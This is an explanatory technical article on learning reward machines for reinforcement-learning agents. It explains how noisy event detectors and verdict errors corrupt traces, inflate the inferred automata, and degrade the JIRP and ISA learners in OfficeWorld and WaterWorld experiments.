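# Learning reward machines from noisy event labels and random rewards

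## Reward machines and how they are learned from traces

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes the reward for a reinforcement-learning agent. It moves between a few states in response to high-level events, such as "coffee collected" or "office reached", and outputs a reward at each step. The formalism dates from 2018, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of it in *Reward Machines*. They reasoned that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so the agent may as well see its structure instead of querying a black box. A designer can write the machine by hand, but several research groups have since worked on inferring it from recorded episodes. Most of their methods assume that the agent detects every event correctly and that the same behaviour always earns the same reward.

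In reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s* chooses an action *a*, moves to a new state *s′* and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, keeps an estimate *q(s, a)* of the discounted sum of rewards that follows from taking *a* in *s* and acting well afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in *s′*.

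### The Coffee task

Many useful rewards violate the Markov condition. The standard example is the Coffee task in OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 columns and 9 rows in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. Some squares hold a coffee machine, one is the office, and others hold decorations that break when the agent steps on them. The agent must fetch coffee and take it to the office without breaking a decoration. It receives a reward of 1 for succeeding and 0 otherwise. The episode ends when the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration.

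The agent observes only its own square. Stepping onto the office square earns a reward of 1 if the agent has been to the coffee machine and 0 if it has not, although the square and the action are the same in both cases. Q-learning over squares would combine the two cases into one value estimate that is wrong for both.

A labelled Markov decision process adds what is missing. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, write it as a tuple

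$$\langle S, s_0, A, p, r, \tau, \gamma, \mathcal{P}, L \rangle.$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $\gamma$ are the states, the actions and the discount factor, $s_0$ is the initial state, and $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The reward function $r$ takes the whole history as input. The termination function $\tau$ indicates whether the episode is over and whether the agent has reached the goal. $\mathcal{P}$ is a finite set of propositions, one per high-level event. The labelling function $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ maps each transition to its event label, the set of propositions true at that step, which is empty on most squares. The labels must keep enough information to determine the reward and when an episode ends.

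In the same notation, a reward machine is a tuple

$$\langle U, \mathcal{P}, \delta^u, \delta^r, u_0, u_A, u_R \rangle,$$

with a finite set $U$ of machine states, a transition function $\delta^u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U$, a function $\delta^r : U \times U \to \mathbb{R}$ that assigns a reward to each move, an initial state $u_0$, an accepting state $u_A$ for success and a rejecting state $u_R$ for failure beyond repair. Definitions differ in small ways. Toro Icarte and colleagues, for instance, also allow a machine state to output an entire reward function instead of a number.

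Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*, spell out a four-state automaton for the Coffee task. Adding a reward of 1 for entering $u_A$ gives this machine:

| From | Condition on the label | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | coffee, no office | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee and office together | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_0$ | decoration, no coffee | $u_R$ | 0 |
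| $u_1$ | office | $u_A$ | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration, no office | $u_R$ | 0 |

Any other label leaves the machine in its current state, and $u_A$ and $u_R$ have no outgoing edges. The row with both coffee and office covers grids where the two share a square. The "no office" and "no coffee" clauses keep the machine deterministic, since without them one label could satisfy two outgoing edges.

Suppose the agent starts one square to the right of a coffee machine, steps left, comes back, and walks down two squares to the office.

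| Step | Square | Label | Machine moves | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | {} | $u_0 \to u_0$ | – |
| 1 | (3, 6) | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | {} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | {} | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | (4, 4) | {office} | $u_1 \to u_A$ | 1 |

If the agent had skipped the detour, the labels would have been {}, {}, {office}. The machine would still be in $u_0$, the reward would be 0, and the episode would continue.

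A trace is the label column together with the rewards or the outcome. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace ends in failure, and an incomplete trace stops before either. A machine is valid for a trace when its last state agrees with the outcome: $u_A$ for a goal trace, $u_R$ for a dead-end trace, and any other state for an incomplete one. Reward machines can express the regular languages, which cover sequences, loops and conditions, but they cannot keep an unbounded count of visits to a square because their memory is finite.

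### Learning to act with a known machine

The machine state $u_1$ stands for "coffee in hand, nothing broken", which the agent's coordinates leave out. When the coordinates $s$ and the machine state $u$ are combined into a pair $(s, u)$, the reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, and the pairs form an ordinary MDP. An action $a$ leads from $(s, u)$ to $(s', u')$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ if $u' = \delta^u(u, L(s,a,s'))$, and with probability zero otherwise. Any standard algorithm can run on this product of environment and machine, and a method that finds optimal policies for MDPs will also find one here.

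Running plain Q-learning on the product wastes experience, however. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) keeps a separate value function $q_u$ for each machine state and updates all of them after every step, whichever state the machine is really in:

$$q_u(s,a) \leftarrow q_u(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r_u + \gamma \max_{a'} q_{u'}(s',a') - q_u(s,a) \right],$$

where $u' = \delta^u(u, L(s,a,s'))$, $r_u$ is the reward the machine outputs for that move, and α is the learning rate. When $u'$ is terminal, the term with γ drops out.

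When the agent walks from (4, 5) down to the office without coffee, it earns no reward for $q_{u_0}$, and the machine stays in $u_0$. In $u_1$, the same step would have completed the task, so the update to $q_{u_1}$ moves the value of "down" at (4, 5) towards 1. The agent therefore starts learning to deliver coffee before it has ever found any. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that QRM converges to an optimal policy if it uses a table of values and visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

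This efficiency depends on correct labels, because a single label determines where every $q_u$ gets its next value. If the office detector fires in an empty corridor, $q_{u_1}$ is updated as if reaching the corridor earned a reward of 1, even if the agent holds no coffee at the time.

### Inferring the machine from traces

When nobody supplies the machine, the agent has to build one from what it records. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a loop for this, known as JIRP:

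1. Start with some hypothesis machine and an empty set of stored traces.
2. Run an episode of QRM with the hypothesis, taking the reward of the actual step from the environment, and record the labels and the rewards.
3. Feed the labels to the hypothesis. If it outputs the observed rewards, go back to step 2.
4. If any reward differs, the trace is a counterexample. Store it, infer the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace exactly, reset the value functions, and go back to step 2.

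Deciding whether a consistent machine with at most *k* states exists is NP-complete, so finding the smallest one is hard. Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment satisfying a logical formula. For *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, they write a formula that has a solution exactly when a *k*-state machine fits the stored traces, and they stop when the solver first finds a solution. Their proof that JIRP converges to an optimal policy depends on the machine being minimal and the episodes being sufficiently long. In their driving scenario, where a car must obey right-of-way rules on the way to its destination, JIRP reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while the two baselines still earned almost no reward after as many as two million.

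ISA, the learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, follows the same loop but checks outcomes instead of rewards. It finds a counterexample when the agent reaches the goal but the machine is not in $u_A$, when the agent hits a dead end but the machine is not in $u_R$, or when the episode is still running but the machine is already in $u_A$ or $u_R$. ISA then calls ILASP, a system that learns logic programs from examples, and adds a machine state whenever no automaton of the current size fits.

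In a possible run on the Coffee task, the initial automaton has no edges, so the first successful delivery, with labels {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, is a counterexample. An automaton with a single edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$ on "office" accepts this trace. Later the agent enters the office without coffee, and the automaton moves to $u_A$ although the episode does not end. ISA therefore stores {}, {office} as an incomplete trace. Changing the edge's label to "coffee" fits both traces, but then the agent picks up a coffee and the episode again continues. Now neither event alone can lead from $u_0$ to $u_A$, and neither can the empty label, which begins every trace, so no automaton with a single non-terminal state fits the traces. ISA adds $u_1$, which allows a path from $u_0$ through $u_1$ to $u_A$.

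The learner can rule out an automaton only if some trace contradicts it. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a grid in which the agent must cross the coffee square to reach the office. Every visit to the office is then a success, so ISA learns an automaton that does not depend on coffee. They train on sets of different grids partly for this reason.

Relearning the automaton also makes the agent forget everything it learned, because ISA resets all its QRM value functions when the automaton changes. This loss is worth accepting when the counterexample is genuine.

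### Where chance can enter

Some randomness is harmless. If the agent slips and lands on a neighbouring square, the transition probabilities $p$ already account for it, and the label still describes the square where the agent landed. Randomness causes problems in four other places.

The detected events can be wrong. For example, a coffee detector may fire in the corridor or fail to fire at the coffee machine, so that the trace no longer matches what happened. Xu and colleagues rule out such errors in their driving example by assuming that the car correctly senses whether it is on a priority road. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) adapts JIRP to settings where the agent is uncertain about the labelling function. Parac and colleagues replace $L$ with a function that returns a probability for each event.

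The recorded outcome of a trace can also be wrong. For example, a person scoring the episode might record a failure even though the agent delivered the coffee with every decoration intact. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always knows for certain whether and how an episode has ended. They consider this reasonable when a human supervisor judges completion, which is fair for coffee deliveries but less obviously so for tasks whose success is hard to see.

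The reward value can vary even when the events and the verdict are right. Suppose the reward for bringing the office coffee falls anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. An ordinary reward machine cannot express this because it outputs one fixed number per move. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) instead use machines that output probability distributions.

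Finally, a reward machine's transitions can be random. A survey by Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, gives the example of a coffee machine that malfunctions one time in ten and dispenses substandard coffee, for which the agent gets no reward. The label is "coffee" either way. On that label, a probabilistic reward machine moves to one state with probability 0.9 and to another with probability 0.1. The survey also models the same task as a stochastic reward machine, in which the reward is random instead of the transition, so which kind of machine to use is partly the modeller's choice.

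### Symbol noise and classification noise

Errors in the events of a trace are symbol noise, and errors in its verdict are classification noise. The distinction comes from older work on learning automata from examples, where a trace is a word and each event label is a letter. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2022), which tests a classic automaton learner, models the two separately. One noise model inverts the verdict on a word with a small probability. Another replaces each letter, with a small probability, by one drawn uniformly from the alphabet and then classifies the altered word, so the learner receives the original word with the altered word's verdict. A reward-machine learner with faulty detectors instead receives the altered word with the original word's verdict.

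Mismatches caused by event labels behave differently from those caused by rewards, and a remedy for one kind can fail on the other.

Classification noise can change the single verdict on each trace but leaves the event labels intact. If the agent repeats a sequence of events many times and the scorer errs less than half the time, a majority vote over the recorded verdicts will tend to recover the correct one. Symbol noise can corrupt the label at every step, so it affects long traces more than short ones. Two episodes with the same true events may also produce different recorded words, which may leave no repeated word to vote on.

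The damage from a wrong symbol also depends on the machine's current state. A false "coffee" in $u_1$ changes nothing. If the real coffee is missed in $u_0$, the machine is still in $u_0$ when the delivery succeeds, so the trace appears to reach the goal without coffee. A false "decoration" sends the machine to $u_R$, where it stays whatever labels follow. A flipped verdict makes the trace support the wrong outcome regardless of the machine's state.

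Symbol noise can also cause errors after learning ends. An agent with a correct machine no longer needs feedback on whether it succeeded in order to act, but it still needs labels at every step to track the machine's state. Faulty detectors can therefore make it walk to the office without coffee.

In the counterexample loop, a wrong hypothesis, a wrong label and a wrong verdict can all produce the same signal, a mismatch between the machine's last state and the outcome. As Parac and colleagues point out, when labels are noisy the learner cannot determine for certain whether a trace really contradicts the machine, and a learner that tries to fit every trace will build the sensor's errors into the machine.

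## Noisy event labels and what they do to a trace

Detectors make mistakes for ordinary reasons. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe an autonomous car that loses reward for driving through a red light. Slush on the camera lens, sun glare or a truck in the way can hide the colour of the light. In another example, a mining robot cannot reliably distinguish gold from a less valuable mineral. A reward machine needs a definite yes or no for "red light" or "gold", but in these cases the agent can only guess.

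### From a detection to a probability

Parac and colleagues write this guess as a noisy labelling function $\tilde{L}$. For each transition, it gives every event $l$ in $\mathcal{P}$ the probability that the event really occurred:

$$\tilde{L}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \{ \langle l, P(l = \top \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \rangle : l \in \mathcal{P} \},$$

where $\top$ means "true". A noisy trace is the sequence of these outputs over an episode, beginning with one for the initial state. Where an ordinary trace has {coffee}, a noisy trace might have {coffee: 0.65, office: 0.0001}. The rest of the labelled MDP stays the same.

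Any model that supplies the probabilities will do. In most of their experiments, Parac and colleagues use one binary detector per event, which either fires or stays silent. Its sensitivity is the chance that it fires when the event is present, and its specificity is the chance that it stays silent when the event is absent. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the event, before the agent consults the detector. Bayes' rule then gives

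$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \cdot p}{\text{sensitivity} \cdot p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)},$$

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{(1 - \text{sensitivity}) \, p}{(1 - \text{sensitivity}) \, p + \text{specificity} \, (1 - p)}.$$

In their worked example, coffee is on 2 of the 108 squares in OfficeWorld, so $p = 2/108$, and the coffee detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. When the detector fires, the probability of coffee is only about 0.65. When it doesn't fire, the probability is about 0.0002.

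Even a detector this good produces many false detections, because the agent is rarely on coffee. If the agent takes 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, it lands on coffee 200 times, and the detector fires on 198 of them. The detector also fires by mistake on 1% of the other 10,600 steps, which adds 106 false detections. Of the 304 detections, 198 are real, or 65%. The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't fire, because it misses coffee on only 2 of those 10,496 steps.

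This is the base-rate effect. When an event is rare, even a small error rate on the many steps without it produces a large share of the detections. The office occupies a single square, so a detection from an equally good office detector is real only 48% of the time. Better sensitivity hardly helps, since even if the coffee detector never missed, only 65% of its detections would be real. Raising its specificity to 0.999 would increase that share to 95%.

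The prior is a rough guess. Parac and colleagues set it to the relative occurrence of each event in the environment, which in the example is its share of the squares. An agent that has learned to fetch coffee visits the coffee machine far more often than once in 54 steps. If one step in ten takes it there, the same detection is real 92% of the time, so the fixed prior underestimates that probability.

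### What "sensor confidence" measures

Parac and colleagues vary the noise in their experiments by setting a "sensor confidence" of 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8, a term that is easy to misread. They describe it as the detector's accuracy and equate 0.8 with a 20% error rate. Taken literally, that means a coffee detector would be wrong on one step in five. In a 500-step episode, the limit for the Coffee task, it would falsely report coffee about 98 times, and only 7% of its detections would be real.

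However, they also explain that they set sensitivity and specificity to a common value, chosen so that these figures are the posterior probabilities. On this reading, 0.8 is the probability that a detection is real. The earlier conference version, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It uses "sensor confidence" to mean the common value itself, which the researchers choose so that a detection is right with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5.

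A side experiment in the 2026 article also suggests that the confidence is not the detector's accuracy. Parac and colleagues treated an event as true whenever its probability exceeded a fixed cut-off. At a confidence of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well and a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every event. If 0.8 were the accuracy, a coffee detection would have a probability of 0.07 and fall below both cut-offs.

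The 2026 article does not print the sensitivity and specificity behind each level, but simple arithmetic recovers them if coffee again occupies 2 squares in 108. There are then 53 squares without coffee for every square with it. For a detection to be real with odds of 4 to 1, the common value $x$ must satisfy $x/(1-x) = 53 \times 4 = 212$, which gives $x \approx 0.995$. The same calculation works for the other levels, with the agent's steps again spread evenly over the grid:

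| Chance that a coffee detection is real | Sensitivity and specificity | False coffee detections in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.998 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.995 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 (2024 version only) | 0.981 | 9.1 |

At the 0.8 level, the detector makes about nine real detections for every two false ones. Even the noisiest detector in the 2026 experiments is therefore fairly good. It is wrong on about one step in 213, and nearly all its errors are false alarms. In the main experiments, only the detector for the task's first required event is noisy (if the task has no fixed first event, the coffee and mail detectors are both noisy). Success at "80% confidence" therefore does not show that a learner could cope with a camera that misreads one frame in five.

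Accuracy is a poor measure for rare events, because a coffee detector that never fires is still right on 98% of the squares.

### How fast clean traces run out

A learner that works from whole traces needs some traces with no errors, or at least none that matter. If each step's label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, a trace of $n$ steps has no errors with probability $(1-e)^n$.

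| Error per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47% (coffee detector at 0.8 confidence) | 91% | 62% | 10% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | practically none |

If each step has a 5% chance of being mislabelled, two out of three short episodes contain a mistake. An untrained agent wanders, so its episodes are long and rarely free of errors, yet it has to infer its first reward machine from them.

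The error $e$ applies to the whole label, which combines the outputs of several detectors. OfficeWorld has eight events: coffee, mail, the office, decorations and four marked locations A, B, C and D. If each of the eight detectors is wrong 1% of the time, some part of the label is wrong on nearly 8% of steps, and only 20% of 20-step traces have no label errors, compared with 82% for a single noisy detector. Adding a detector makes error-free traces rarer even if its event is irrelevant to the task.

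These figures somewhat overstate the problem because they include harmless errors, such as a false "mail" in the Coffee task. But errors have more chances to matter in a task with more stages. Parac and colleagues attribute their learner's trouble with longer sequences of locations to the exponential loss of error-free goal traces.

### When errors are not independent

To turn detections into a noisy trace, Parac and colleagues assume that the probability of each event depends only on the output of its own detector:

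$$P(l = \top \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = P(l = \top \mid \text{output of the detector for } l).$$

Treating events as independent is common in work on noisy labels, and it simplifies the calculation because the probability of a whole label is then a product over its events. However, it discards information about which events can occur together. Suppose that no square in a grid holds both coffee and the office, so the label {coffee, office} is impossible, and that both detectors from the worked example fire at once. Treated separately, the two events have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.48, so the impossible label receives a probability of 0.31. On that label the Coffee machine jumps from $u_0$ straight to $u_A$. Applying Bayes' rule to the two detections together gives 0.49 for coffee alone, 0.25 for the office alone and 0.26 for neither.

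The same difficulty arises when an agent combines labels from successive steps to track its place in the machine. The usual method treats each label as independent evidence. Suppose a camera always mistakes a particular potted plant for a coffee machine, with a probability of 0.65 attached to each detection. If the agent stays beside the plant for three steps, the method gives a probability of 1 − 0.35³, or about 0.96, that the agent has found coffee. Parac and colleagues calculate the same rise for an agent that pushes against a wall and stays on one square. The second and third detections add no information, so the probability should have stayed at 0.65.

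Treating repeated noisy labels as independent can push the estimated probability of an event arbitrarily close to 1, even when the correct probability is low. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a robot that digs in a square it believes to hold gold with probability 0.3. If each dig is treated as an independent chance of finding gold, the probability that the robot has gold after *k* digs is 1 − 0.7<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The correct probability is 0.3 however many times it digs there, because either every dig in that square yields gold or none does.

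This can happen even when every sensor works correctly. In the earlier paper, Li and colleagues describe a cleaning robot in a hallway outside a kitchen that it cannot see into. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done already, and 1/3 remains the best possible estimate at every step. But if the robot treats its estimates at different steps as independent, then after *t* steps it calculates a probability of 1 − (2/3)<sup>*t*</sup> that the dishes were clean at some point. This probability approaches 1 as the robot waits, so it becomes convinced that the kitchen is clean.

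The step-by-step calculation is also wrong for a detector whose errors are independent from one reading to the next. If the 0.99 detector fires three times on one square, Bayes' rule puts the probability of coffee above 0.9999, but the step-by-step calculation gives 0.96. If the detector fires once and then stays silent twice on the same square, the probability should fall to about 0.0002, but the calculation leaves it at 0.65. It treats the presence of coffee as a new draw at every step, although a coffee machine does not appear or disappear between readings of the same square.

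The clean-trace calculation also fails when errors repeat. If the camera always misreads one particular square out of a hundred and reads the rest correctly, the average error rate is 1%, but every trace that crosses that square is corrupted and all others are clean. Running the same route again produces the same wrong label, so averaging over repetitions cannot remove it.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that it had little practical effect in their experiments. But most of those experiments use simulated detectors with a fixed chance of error, and a camera that always mislabels the same object would be a harder test.

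### Detectors trained from data

In one experiment, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated detectors with linear classifiers. They trained the classifiers on correctly labeled observations from 1,000 random episodes in OfficeWorld and measured each one by its F1 score over ten runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of detections that are real, and recall, or sensitivity. It doesn't count the times a detector correctly reports no event, so a detector for a rare event cannot score well by never firing.

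| Event | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Coffee | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Location D | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Location B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Location C | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Location A | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Office | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Decoration | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The simulated coffee detector has an F1 of about 0.95 at a confidence of 0.9 and about 0.89 at 0.8, by the arithmetic above. The trained coffee classifier roughly matches the simulated detector at 0.9, while the office and decoration classifiers are well below it even at 0.8. The decoration classifier's F1 of 0.59 could mean that 41% of its detections are false and that it misses 41% of the decorations.

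The weakest classifiers are those for the two events that end an episode of the Coffee task, where a single error can make the machine's last state inconsistent with the outcome. Agents with these classifiers performed below the optimum even when they had the correct machine. A linear classifier also returns the same output for the same input, so its errors can be correlated, which violates the independence assumption.

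More training data does not always make event labels reliable. Li and colleagues trained neural networks as detectors on 2,000 episodes per environment, and the events that mattered most for the agent's decisions remained uncertain. In two of the environments, they kept training the networks on new data while the agent learned, to check that a shortage of examples was not the cause. One was a driving task in which the car has only a forward-facing camera. When the car reverses through the junction, the traffic light is out of view, so no amount of training can recover its colour from the image.

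## Exact consistency and how noise defeats it

JIRP and ISA treat event labels as facts and don't use probabilities. If the coffee detector fires, they record "coffee". This works well when the records are correct, but if some are wrong, there may be no machine consistent with every trace, or the smallest consistent machine may be larger than the task requires because part of it reproduces the errors.

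### The exact-consistency task

Xu and colleagues define the task for a finite set $X$ of traces, each a pair $(\lambda, \rho)$ of a label sequence and a reward sequence. The learner must construct a machine $\mathcal{A}$ with

$$\mathcal{A}(\lambda) = \rho \quad \text{for every } (\lambda, \rho) \in X,$$

and no consistent machine may have fewer states. They call this passive learning, because the learner cannot ask what reward some other sequence would have earned. The demand for the fewest states works as Occam's razor. Without it, a learner could memorise the traces by giving every distinct beginning of a trace its own state. That machine would reproduce every recorded reward and predict nothing about new traces.

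Corazza and colleagues, who extend JIRP's logical formula to noisy rewards, write out its constraints. If their tolerance for noise is set to zero, the formula uses three kinds of variable:

- $d_{p,\ell,q}$ is true if the machine moves from state $p$ to state $q$ on label $\ell$.
- $x_{\lambda,p}$ is true if the machine is in state $p$ after reading the label sequence $\lambda$.
- $o_{p,\ell}$ is the reward that the machine outputs on label $\ell$ in state $p$.

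The machine must start in its initial state and have exactly one successor for each state and label. Two other constraints make it consistent with the stored traces. If a stored trace begins with $\lambda$ followed by $\ell$, then $x_{\lambda,p}$ and $d_{p,\ell,q}$ imply $x_{\lambda\ell,q}$. If the trace records reward $r$ for that $\ell$, then $x_{\lambda,p}$ implies $o_{p,\ell} = r$. A solution to the formula directly specifies a machine.

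ISA gives ILASP a set of possible edges, the rules for moving through an automaton, and one example per trace. The resulting logic program must derive "accept" for a goal trace, "reject" for a dead-end trace and neither for an incomplete one. ILASP can attach a finite penalty to an example and leave it unexplained if explaining it would add more than that penalty to the objective ILASP minimizes. ISA does not use this option, so the program must explain every trace.

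Both methods have convergence proofs that depend on correct traces. The true machine agrees with every correct trace, so the smallest consistent machine never has more states than the true one. There are only finitely many machine structures up to that size, and each counterexample permanently rules out the current hypothesis, so the learner eventually stops changing its hypothesis.

A single wrong trace can break this argument. If the true machine is inconsistent with the trace, it is no longer a candidate. Neither method deletes stored traces, so the true machine remains excluded for the rest of training, and nothing limits the size of the hypotheses any more.

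### Traces that contradict each other

Suppose the agent picks up coffee on its way to the office, but the detector misses it. In another episode, the agent takes a different route of the same length and arrives without coffee.

| What happened | Labels | Rewards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee collected but missed by the detector | {}, {}, {office} | 0, 0, 1 | Goal |
| No coffee collected | {}, {}, {office} | 0, 0, 0 | Incomplete |

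A reward machine is deterministic, so however many states it has, it reaches the same state and outputs the same rewards whenever it reads the same sequence of labels. ISA would need that state to be $u_A$ for one trace and not $u_A$ for the other. JIRP would need one variable $o_{p,\ell}$ to equal both 1 and 0.

Corazza and colleagues call such traces prefix-inconsistent, meaning that for some *i*, their first *i* labels are the same but their first *i* rewards differ. A program can easily find these conflicts by comparing prefixes, but this doesn't show which trace is wrong.

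Without this check, a program that adds a state after each failure will keep searching until it runs out of time, because JIRP's formula has no solution for any number of states.

Contradictions can also come from a fixed error in the agent's beliefs about its surroundings. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* describes a workspace with two rows of five squares. The coffee is on the second square of the upper row, and the office is on the fourth square of the lower row. The agent wrongly believes there is an obstacle on the coffee square and a second office directly above the real one. It walks along the upper row, collects the coffee, crosses the imaginary office and steps down into the real one. Its labels are {}, {coffee, obstacle}, {}, {office}, {office}, and it earns a reward of 1 on the last step. The true machine enters its failure state at the second label, so it never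 outputs that reward.

No other machine can represent the task with these labels either. If the agent spends the last step pushing against the wall above the imaginary office, it records the same five labels and earns nothing. More exploration does not resolve the conflict, because the same squares always produce the same labels.

### Machines that encode the errors

When a false label makes a sequence unique, a consistent machine still exists, but it may need extra states. Four traces from the Coffee task, written with rewards as JIRP records them, illustrate this.

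| Trace | What happened | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee delivered | {}, {coffee}, {}, {office} | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | Office reached without coffee | {}, {office} | 0, 0 |
| 3 | Office reached without coffee | {}, {}, {office} | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | False coffee detection, then office | {}, {coffee}, {office} | 0, 0, 0 |

Two states are enough for traces 1 to 3, one before the coffee and one after it. JIRP needs no separate states for success and failure here because it only has to match the rewards.

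Trace 4 requires a third state. Reaching the office must earn 0 after the label sequences ({}), ({}, {}) and ({}, {coffee}), but 1 after ({}, {coffee}, {}). In a two-state machine, the three sequences that earn 0 would have to end in the same state. An empty label would then have to keep the machine in that state after ({}) but move it to the other state after ({}, {coffee}), which is impossible in a deterministic machine.

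In a three-state solution, "coffee" leads to a waiting state in which reaching the office earns nothing, and the next empty label leads to a state in which reaching it earns 1. Under this machine, the agent must take at least one uneventful step between the coffee and the office to earn the reward. This rule is false, but it is harmless if the real coffee machine is never next to the office.

Another error may make it impossible to fit every trace. Suppose the detector falsely reports coffee one step earlier on another empty-handed trip, so that the labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {office} and every reward is 0. These labels match those of the real delivery in trace 1, but the rewards differ, so no machine fits both traces.

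Some learners make such collisions more likely by compressing traces. Parac and colleagues, following earlier work that includes ISA, remove all empty labels and then merge identical neighbouring labels. This makes the learning problem smaller, but traces 1 and 4 both become {coffee}, {office}. A false detection that would have required one extra state without compression now causes a contradiction.

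Noise can occasionally help. When the agent has to cross the coffee square to reach the office, a minimal learner normally leaves coffee out of the machine. Parac and colleagues point out that false detections may break this kind of dependence between events. For example, a false detection of "office" before the coffee produces the incomplete trace {office}, which rules out a machine that accepts on "office" alone.

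### Why the growth does not stop

False labels from independent detector errors follow no rule that the machine could encode. A machine revised to fit ten of them is no better at predicting the eleventh, so the next harmful error produces another counterexample.

A counting argument gives an idea of the growth. A machine with *k* states and *m* labels has *km* entries in its transition table. If rewards are 0 or 1, each entry has *k* possible destinations and 2 possible rewards, so there are at most $(2k)^{km}$ machines. Now take *N* different label sequences whose final rewards are unpredictable. They allow $2^N$ patterns of rewards, and *k* states can be enough for all of them only if

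$$km \log_2(2k) \geq N.$$

The Coffee task needs only two states in JIRP's form. But with three labels (empty, coffee and office), some patterns on 100 sequences need at least 9 states, and some on 1,000 need at least 51. Real detector errors are less erratic than this worst case.

Both methods make the problem worse by storing only counterexamples. If the hypothesis is correct, clean traces never contradict it, so the learner adds only corrupted ones. It may have seen hundreds of clean deliveries that contradict the error, but it has not kept them.

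Larger machines are also harder to find. Ten traces of 500 steps have up to 5,000 distinct prefixes, and JIRP's formula needs a constraint for each prefix and each pair of states, or up to 20,000 constraints for two states and 500,000 for ten. The solver must also show that each size fails before it tries the next.

Each new machine also resets the value functions, which makes the policy worse. Xu and colleagues reduce this loss by copying value functions between equivalent states of successive machines. They also collect counterexamples in batches so that JIRP relearns the machine less often. Neither measure removes the corrupted traces from the sample.

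### ISA with unreliable detectors

Parac and colleagues tested ISA at sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 in the main set-up, where usually only the detector for the first required event is noisy. They used three OfficeWorld tasks and three WaterWorld tasks. In WaterWorld, the agent steers a ball among twelve moving balls in six colours and detects a ball's colour by touching it. Each OfficeWorld experiment used five sets of ten random maps, and each WaterWorld experiment used five random seeds. In both environments, the agent received a reward of 1 for success, −1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise.

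| Task | Required events | ISA with perfect detectors | ISA with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee, then office | Performs well | Much worse |
| CoffeeMail | Coffee and mail in either order, then office | Performs well | Even lower than on Coffee |
| VisitABCD | A, B, C and D in order | Performs well | Does not converge |
| RGB | Red, green and blue in order | Performs well | Much worse |
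| RG-B | Red before green, blue at any point | Better than with noise | Worse |
| RGBC | Red, green, blue and cyan in order | Fails | Fails |

The article presents these results as learning curves and does not tabulate final returns, so it gives no single figure for "much worse". The noise was mild, with the coffee detector giving about one false detection in 500 steps at a confidence of 0.9. ISA's performance breaks down somewhere between that level and perfect detection, but three noise levels are too few to show where.

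ISA failed on RGBC even with perfect detectors, so its failure there should not count as evidence about noise. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had earlier obtained better results on this task. Parac and colleagues attribute the failure to their own training set-up, which runs many episodes in parallel and checks for counterexamples only at the end of each iteration. All conflicting traces then reach ILASP at once, making the learning problem so large that ISA times out.

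The same set-up may have hurt ISA in the noisy runs. If the batch size of 32,768 counts agent steps, one iteration contains at least 65 Coffee episodes or 218 WaterWorld episodes. The original ISA relearns after each counterexample, so it would start with smaller problems. But it would still have to satisfy every corrupted trace it stored, so it would probably just fail later.

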